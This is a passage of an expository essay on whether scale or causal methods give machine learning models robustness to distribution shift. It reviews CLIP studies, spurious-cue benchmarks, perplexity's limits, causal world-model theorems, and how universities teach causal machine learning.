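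*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that the model closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven shifted datasets. Fitting a classifier to CLIP's representations using ImageNet's training labels then raised held-out accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but slightly reduced average accuracy on the shifted datasets.

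CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so Fang and colleagues tested the possible explanations for its robustness separately. To test whether captions were responsible, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. A CLIP model trained on these images and captions was no more robust than an ordinary classifier trained on the same images. They also trained a network on 15 million varied Flickr images without their text, then fine-tuned it on labels found by searching the captions for class names. Its effective robustness was close to that of a CLIP model trained on the same collection.

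The number of images did not explain the advantage either, since Miller and colleagues had found that more data from the same source only moves a model along the line. Fang and colleagues conclude that the main cause was the greater diversity of the training images. This supports a version of the scaling argument in which a large dataset helps because it covers more environments.

### Robust to drawings, or trained on drawings?

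Ordinary ImageNet models do badly on sketches and paintings. CLIP does much better, but it was trained on images from the web, which include many sketches and paintings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how much of CLIP's success came from training on such images (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort about 200 million more. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images with different contents.

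| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The loss, measured against a model trained on a random sample of equal size, was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so more photographs would probably not have closed the gap.

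This result means that a good score on sketches is poor evidence of how CLIP would do on a kind of image the web lacks. A defender of scale can still accept it, because the remedy was to include drawings, and a random sample of the web already had enough of them. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy, so there was some transfer between the two kinds of image.

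Radford and colleagues had found such a case themselves. CLIP classified only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, worse than a simple logistic regression on the raw pixels. A search of the training data found almost no similar images. They describe CLIP as an attempt to get around brittle generalisation by making all data "effectively in-distribution", and call that hope naive. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) likewise found that CLIP's advantage over standard models was generally limited to natural shifts.

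### Tests of newer models

Newer models can do well even on images that are rare in their training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that the blur and noise in older robustness tests are common on the web and so no longer test models on anything new. They made six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical lines, and showed the distorted images to 19 people in a laboratory and to 58 vision models. Many models did badly, but the best matched or beat the best human participants. This is better evidence that scale helps than CLIP's score on sketches, because the models had probably trained on few if any images like these.

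A distortion makes an object harder to recognise without reversing any association between the object and its surroundings. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models that answer questions about images on cases where such an association misleads. For example, a model may answer that it is raining because someone in a sunny scene is holding an umbrella. The researchers started with the 11,225 questions, out of 55,911, that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers picked out the errors that a misleading cue seemed to explain. For each cue, the researchers generated ten images with it and ten without. They kept the 124 cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by at least 30 percentage points.

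| Model | Original images with the cue | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models in the study did worse than guessing on the original images. This overstates the problem because the researchers chose questions that GPT-4o had already got wrong, and the 124 cues come from only 0.2% of the questions they started with. But models from other companies failed on the same images, which suggests that they had learned similar shortcuts from similar training data. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

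The remedies tried in the study give the scaling side some support. Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its accuracy on the original images from 16% to 42%. Training on a variety of misleading cues also helped with cues left out of the training. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on generated images for some of the cues, its accuracy on the others rose from 35% to 78%. The fine-tuned model lost about 14% of its performance on ordinary questions, presumably because the shortcuts had often been useful there.

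Irrelevant text can affect language models in a similar way. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes an automated search for text that is unrelated to a task but changes a model's answers. Some of these prompts raised a model's accuracy on a benchmark, and others lowered it. They usually worked better than a direct instruction at making a model give even or prime numbers. The study is evidence that this weakness exists, but much weaker evidence of how often ordinary users encounter it, because the prompts came from an automated search.

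Models could also answer causal questions well by exploiting patterns in the questions instead of reasoning. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports large gains from fine-tuning on artificial causal problems, and notes that an earlier study with similar gains had not checked whether its models were doing this.

### Frequent, probable and correct

Lopez-Paz responds to the scaling hypothesis by arguing that the world keeps producing new environments, so some uses of a model will always be out of distribution. No collection of hospital records from before the pandemic, however large, could have contained a case of COVID-19. Scale also cannot expose a shortcut that works throughout the training data. If nearly every scan of a collapsed lung on the web shows a chest tube, more scans from the web will just show the same association.

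His other objection is to the training objective. Developers train language models mainly by maximum likelihood, which means raising the probability the model gives to the text in its training data. This rewards a model for matching what is frequent in that text, and it conflates how often the model is right with how confident it is. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. With two options, a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 51% is right and has a loss of 0.67, while one that gives it 49% is wrong and has a loss of 0.71. A model that gives it 1% is also wrong, but has a loss of 4.6.

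Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work out what this means for choosing between models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and developers often prefer the model with the lower value. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy $a$ and always gives its chosen answer the probability $1-\gamma$. Its average loss is

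$$L = -a\log(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\log\gamma$$

A model that is 70% accurate and 70% confident has a loss of 0.61. One that is 80% accurate and 99% confident has a loss of 0.93, so the less accurate model has the better perplexity. At 99% confidence, a model would need to be 87% accurate to match the first model's loss.

Distribution shift can easily create this situation, because a model may stay just as confident while its accuracy falls. Veličković and colleagues trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to tell whether a string of up to 16 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. They saved a copy every 100 training steps and measured its loss and accuracy. On new strings of familiar lengths, the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94, so copies with lower loss were nearly always more accurate. On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was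 positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses.

Averaging the loss over a long text can also hide an error. If a model copies 1,000 digits with 99% confidence in each and gets one wrong, its average loss rises only from 0.010 to 0.015. The paper proves that, for a broad class of Transformers, if a model confidently copies one sufficiently long string, there is another string that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity.

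These results are a good reason not to choose models by likelihood alone when the data may change. They are weaker evidence against relying on scale, because the experiment used one small network and one task. Many developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, which can reward correct answers directly.

### Varying the context of a prompt

Lopez-Paz accepts likelihood as a way for a model to acquire fluency and broad knowledge. He proposes to look for invariance afterwards, when someone asks the model a question, by treating the context of the question as the environment:

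1. Take a question, such as what could explain a patient's symptoms.
2. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors might change the answer. For the patient, these could be the viewpoints of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist.
3. Have the model answer the question from each perspective, with its reasoning.
4. Give the model all the answers and ask what is invariant across them. If they have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer.
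5. Optionally, fine-tune the model on the question and the invariant answer.

Self-consistency, an existing technique, repeatedly samples a model's answers to the same question in one context and takes a majority vote. Lopez-Paz's procedure varies the context and keeps only what the answers share, which may not have been probable in any single context.

He thinks this might work where IRM struggled, because a written answer can include the reasoning behind it. Before answering "waterbird", a language model might write that it does not recognise the bird but can see water behind it, which exposes the shortcut. This helps only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, and researchers have found that it sometimes does not.

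The procedure is a sketch, and Lopez-Paz reports no experiments with it. He also points out that contexts produced by one model are not independent sources. If three doctors each had an independent 10% chance of making the same mistake, all three would make it in one case in a thousand, but if a model learned the mistake from its training text, its answers from three perspectives could all contain it in one case in ten. Finding such errors requires other models, retrieved documents or experiments. The choice of contexts matters too, because answers from too many perspectives may have nothing useful in common.

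### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask whether a system could cope with distribution shift without learning anything about causes. In their theorems, an agent observes some variables and makes a decision, and its utility depends on the decision and the state of the world. A classifier is an agent that decides which label to predict. Someone then intervenes on the environment, for example by fixing a variable at one value or adding a constant to it, possibly at random. The agent is told what the intervention was but cannot retrain. Its regret, $\delta$, is how far its average utility falls short of the best achievable.

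Apart from exact coincidences in the numbers, they prove the following:

- If the agent decides optimally under every mixture of such interventions, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence utility.
- If its regret is at most $\delta$, its decisions determine an approximate causal model. For small $\delta$ the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to $\delta$, and weak causal links may be missing.
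- Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

We cannot tell from the clinic's records whether disease causes cough or cough causes disease, but we can tell from the decisions of an agent that reliably chooses correctly. Suppose treatment is worthwhile whenever the risk of disease exceeds 5%, and the agent learns that every patient has taken cough medicine. If disease causes cough, the risk is still 11% and the agent should treat, but if cough causes disease, the risk falls to 2.5% and it should not. To make the right choice reliably, the agent must in effect have learned which causes the other.

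An observer can also recover the exact risk. Suppose the agent learns that a random share $p$ of the patients has been cured as well. The risk is then $(1-p) \times 11\%$, which reaches 5% when $p$ is about 55%. An optimal agent stops treating at that point, so an observer who finds the point can calculate the 11%. The proof uses such switching points to recover the rest of the model.

### What the theorem settles and what it leaves open

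The theorem rules out the simplest version of the scaling argument. More records from the first clinic cannot establish whether disease causes cough, so without further assumptions no training method can use them to guarantee good decisions after every intervention. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem implicit in transfer learning. Even unlabelled data from the new environment can help solve it, because an intervention on a cause also changes its effects.

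But the theorem applies however the agent was trained. A model could acquire the necessary causal knowledge by ordinary training on varied data, or from text, without anyone using IRM or drawing a causal graph. Richens and Everitt argue that training for reward across many environments encourages this, though such training cannot succeed if the data don't determine the causal structure.

An experiment with simulated groups of agents suggests that the value of an explicit causal graph depends on what the model can observe. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models with and without the correct graph, all trained on the same data. They predicted equally well in new conditions when they could observe the whole environment, but the graph helped when they could observe only part of it or when the layout changed.

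The theorem also assumes much more than most developers need, because it requires the agent to make good decisions under interventions on every relevant variable, including ones it cannot see. A model that only has to cope with a change in how many patients smoke can predict disease from smoking and cough together, whether the disease causes the cough or the cough causes the disease. The proofs also exclude tasks in which the agent's decision changes the environment that determines its reward, as when a sepsis alert leads to treatment, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks.

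Nobody has shown that a current large model meets the premise, so the theorem does not imply that such models have learned causal models of the world. Whether they could learn them depends partly on their training data. Web photographs show cows in so many places that a model has a good chance of learning to ignore the background. Hospital records cover fewer environments and cannot show how patients will fare under a treatment policy that no hospital has tried.

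## What does the spread of causal machine learning courses show?

Universities already teach causal methods, although researchers still disagree about whether these methods predict better in new environments. Many lecturers publish their syllabuses, so counting courses could help measure how far the ideas have spread, but nobody appears to have published a systematic count over time. Some courses called "causal machine learning" also do not cover distribution shift.

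### Causality in the standard curriculum

In *Causal Inference in AI Education*, Forney and Mueller (2022) wrote that causality was missing from "the vast majority of traditional AI curricula". They gave no figures and cited no survey, and they were trying to persuade other lecturers to teach the subject. The claim is therefore best read as the impression of two people who knew the field well.

They said the gap existed because the relevant research was recent, statisticians and computer scientists cared about different parts of it, and lecturers had no ready-made lesson plans. They therefore suggested small additions to existing courses. In a unit on supervised learning, for example, a lecturer could show how to use a causal graph to choose inputs and to decide which results carry over to a new environment.

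Forney and Mueller also described an undergraduate course that combined causal inference with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. At first they taught causality before reinforcement learning, and students struggled to see what the causal tools were for. Later versions reversed the order and went better. The course covered the transfer of causal knowledge between environments only in the last two of its 15 weeks.

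Universities worldwide use the undergraduate computer science guidelines published by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and two other professional bodies. Eaton and Epstein report in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* that the 2023 edition requires 16 hours of AI teaching out of 270, including four on machine learning. The previous edition, from 2013, had no AI hours that every student had to take.

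ACM's chapter *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) includes estimating performance on held-out data among the topics for every graduate. Its machine learning unit does not list causality or distribution shift, even as optional topics. Students are still expected to explain what can go wrong when evaluating a model, so a lecturer could discuss shift there.

The omission may be weak evidence of how important the committee thought these topics were. Eaton and Epstein explain that the committee kept the required hours as low as possible so that small colleges could comply. But the guidelines are meant to last ten years, so a computer science degree could follow them into the 2030s and teach students to measure held-out accuracy without teaching them when it is misleading.

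### Courses that cover distribution shift

In *Causality-inspired ML/RL*, a lecture at Saarland University in Germany, Magliacane (2026) divides the field into work that uses machine learning for causal inference, such as estimating treatment effects or learning causal graphs from data, and work that uses causal ideas to help machine learning. The second group includes robustness and transfer to new environments, but also reinforcement learning, fairness and interpretability, so only part of it concerns distribution shift.

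The clearest example of a course about shift is Cho's at New York University in spring 2024. It was for master's and doctoral students who knew some machine learning but no causal inference. The preface to his lecture notes puts causal reasoning "at the core of so-called out-of-distribution generalization", but most of the course is a general introduction to causal inference, with topics such as randomised trials and instrumental variables. The chapter on shift takes up about a quarter of the notes.

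That chapter teaches a correction for label shift. A developer replaces the old disease rate in the model with a new estimate, perhaps from a survey. This would correct the cough model's predictions at the second clinic without new records that pair symptoms with diagnoses.

Students also learn a method similar to DANN for searching for invariant features, though Cho warns that its training may not converge. Relying only on invariant features usually lowers accuracy somewhat within a given environment, so he suggests learning them first and then using a few labelled examples from the new environment to add features specific to it.

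Cho also wrote the notes, dated August 2025, for the university's introductory machine learning course for data science students. The last section, on causality, explains why correlation can mislead and says that causal tools can make models more robust to shift, but it calls the subject "out of the scope of this course" and refers students to the 2024 notes. Cho therefore treats causal reasoning as central to generalisation in a specialised course but as further reading in the introductory one.

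Blei's doctoral seminar at Columbia University spends more time on invariance. In spring 2026, three of its 13 weeks covered invariance and causality, probabilistic invariance, and IRM. Blei capped enrolment at 25 and told students that it was "not a survey course or a gentle introduction". Three quarters of the grade came from an original research project, preferably using large, real datasets that are not benchmarks.

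The Saarland seminar was smaller still, with ten students, judging by its schedule for final presentations in July 2026. On the course page, Magliacane (2026) writes that causal reasoning can help make current AI more robust and generalisable. One of the four lectures and one of the three project groups dealt with using causality to improve machine learning.

According to that lecture, using the causal parents is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. In the clinic example, adding cough as an input did no harm when only the number of smokers changed, and using smoking alone failed when unrecorded asbestos exposure differed. In Magliacane's account, transfer depends on whether the chosen inputs make the target independent of the environment.

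Other courses start from distribution shift and treat causality as one approach among several. A course at the Technion in Israel lists 12 topics, including covariate shift, distributional robustness and predictions that change what they predict. The two explicitly causal topics are invariant representations, including IRM, and the difference between causation and spurious correlation. Schölkopf and two colleagues have taught a seminar at ETH Zurich on learning beyond i.i.d. data. It opens with four lectures on the basics of causal inference, statistical learning theory, game theory and dynamical systems. Guest speakers then present related research.

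### Courses that estimate treatment effects

Stanford University's *Foundations of Causal Machine Learning* (2026) is an advanced doctoral course with nine sections, all on identifying or estimating causal effects. None is about distribution shift. Neither the schedule for the University of British Columbia's *Causal Machine Learning* (2025) nor the course description from the Berlin School of Economics (2026) includes a session on distribution shift. The Berlin course covers standard methods from economics before turning to machine learning.

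All three courses teach a family of methods called double or orthogonal machine learning, which shows how different their aim is. Suppose the outcome is $Y = \theta T + g(X) + \varepsilon$, where $T$ is the treatment, $X$ contains background variables such as age, and $\theta$ is the effect to estimate. If $X$ includes every confounder, then

$$Y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = \theta\,\big(T - \mathbb{E}[T \mid X]\big) + \varepsilon$$

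Researchers train one model to predict the outcome from $X$ and another to predict the treatment from $X$. They then regress the errors of the first on the errors of the second, and the slope is an estimate of $\theta$. If older patients receive higher doses and recover more slowly, using the errors removes the influence of age from both dose and recovery. Researchers use the prediction models only to estimate $\theta$, so the models do not need to work at another hospital.

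Computer science departments teach this kind of course too. Leiden University's *Causal Inference for Computer Scientists* (2025) is about predicting the impact of an action from flawed data, and Mount Holyoke College's *Causal Inference for Data Science* (2026) is about estimating cause and effect. At Columbia, Elias Bareinboim, who helped develop the selection diagrams used to reason about new environments, teaches a general course on causal inference. The syllabus for Columbia University's *Causal Inference I* (2023) opens with a problem about intervention rather than prediction, in which $X$ is strongly correlated with $Y$ but a policy that raises $X$ has no effect on $Y$.

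Some courses are hard to classify. Duke Computer Science's *Causal Inference, Fairness, and Explanations in Data Analysis* (2025) applies causal analysis to fairness and explanation. In Magliacane's scheme, this is causality helping machine learning, but it isn't necessarily about distribution shift.

### Enrolment and textbooks

Enrolment in Bareinboim's course at Columbia fell from 52 students in autumn 2024 (Columbia University, 2024) to 26 in autumn 2025 (Columbia University, 2025). The course had 60 places both times.

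By contrast, enrolment rose in a master's course on causal effects in the statistics department. Columbia University's *Fall 2025 Statistics GR5235 section 001* (2025) lists 31 students for 66 places. The listing for the following autumn, Columbia University's *Causal Inference* (2026), already showed all 86 places taken in April. Some of those students may have dropped out before teaching began, so the two figures are not fully comparable.

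Over one year, enrollment halved in the computer science course and nearly tripled in the statistics course. Two terms are too few to establish a trend, and a new timetable or a competing class could explain either the fall or the rise. Neither course description mentions distribution shift.

The two kinds of course also share textbooks. The reading lists for Blei's seminar on invariance, the Saarland seminar and the Stanford course on treatment effects all include *Elements of Causal Inference*, by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, and *Causal Inference in Statistics*, an introduction by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell. Rising sales of these books would be evidence of interest in causal inference, but not of interest in using it to address distribution shift.

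### How to count courses properly

A useful count of causal machine learning courses has to be based on their content. The simplest method, searching course titles for "causal machine learning" or "causal ML", would find Stanford's, UBC's and Saarland's among the courses described here, and only Saarland's covers distribution shift. It would miss Blei's seminar and Cho's 2024 course, "Causal Inference in Machine Learning".

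Someone would need to read each syllabus and record how much time it gives to shift, to effect estimation and to other uses of causality. Recording only whether shift appears would count a single lecture the same as Blei's three weeks. Two people should code the syllabuses independently, since they could disagree about cases like Duke's. They should also note whether each course is compulsory, because a doctoral seminar with ten students is weak evidence of what most graduates learn.

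The count also needs a fixed sample of universities, chosen before anyone looks at their courses. A web search finds universities that teach the subject but does not show how many lack such courses. It can also make the number of courses appear to grow, because recent syllabuses are easier to find than old ones.

Tracking the same universities over time would help distinguish growth in teaching from lecturers changing universities. Magliacane joined Saarland in March 2026 after teaching extensively at the University of Amsterdam. A list of new courses would show a gain at Saarland but not any corresponding loss at Amsterdam. A researcher who found only the latest page for a course might also mistake an established course for a new one. UBC, for example, links to versions of its course from 2022, 2023 and 2024.

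The spread of these courses needs to be measured as a share of all machine learning courses, because the total has probably grown as well. For example, if 20 of 400 machine learning courses covered causal approaches to distribution shift in one year and 40 of 1,000 did a few years later, the number would have doubled but the share would have fallen from 5% to 4%.

Even a well-designed sample might be too small to settle the question. Suppose researchers follow 100 universities for three years, and eight add a unit on causality and distribution shift while three drop one. If additions and removals were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 23% of the time.

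### Why the number of courses might grow

If causal machine learning courses are multiplying, concern about distribution shift is only one possible reason. Economists and medical researchers already used causal inference, and machine learning gives them better tools for it. Columbia University's *Fall 2026 Biostatistics P8122 section 001* (2026) lists 47 students for 50 places in a School of Public Health course on causal methods. Industry demand may also contribute. Stanford University's reading list includes *Business Data Science* and a book on online controlled experiments, which companies use to test changes to their products.

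These are only hints, because a syllabus does not record why a department approved a course or why students chose it. Surveys of students, or job advertisements that list causal inference as a skill, would be better evidence.

Specialised seminars may also reflect what their lecturers study. Blei, Magliacane and Schölkopf all do research on causality, and Blei's reading list includes three papers he co-wrote. A university that hires such a researcher may soon offer a seminar on the subject, whether or not students or employers asked for one.

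Each explanation implies a different pattern of growth. If demand from economics, medicine and industry drives the spread, most new courses should be about treatment effects, and many should be in economics, medical or statistics departments. If lecturers' own research drives it, courses should appear and disappear as people change jobs. If computer scientists now see causality as an answer to distribution shift, the topic should start to appear in ordinary machine learning courses, where Forney and Mueller proposed teaching it. Cho's introductory notes are a small step in that direction, but the 2023 guidelines for machine learning are not.

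### Adoption is not evidence that the methods work

A lecturer can teach a method because it works, because it is influential, or because its failures are instructive. Blei's seminar and the Technion's list of topics both include IRM, even though one of its inventors has called the evidence for it limited.

Blei's published reading list includes the original papers on IRM and risk extrapolation, but not the critiques by Rosenfeld, Kamath and their colleagues, the DomainBed comparison, or Nastl and Hardt's tests on tabular data. The seminar may well have discussed these, since Blei described the schedule as loose and asked students to say where their own solutions fall short. But a student who read only the listed papers would learn much more about why invariance should help than about how often it has actually helped.

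It is also unclear what students gain from these courses. Forney and Mueller reported that their own students were engaged and enjoyed the classes, but acknowledged that this was anecdotal and invited education researchers to study the benefits. Researchers could randomly assign machine learning students to either a unit on causality or extra practice with standard methods. Every student would then build a model from the same hospitals' records, and the researchers would test the models at a hospital whose records the students had not seen.
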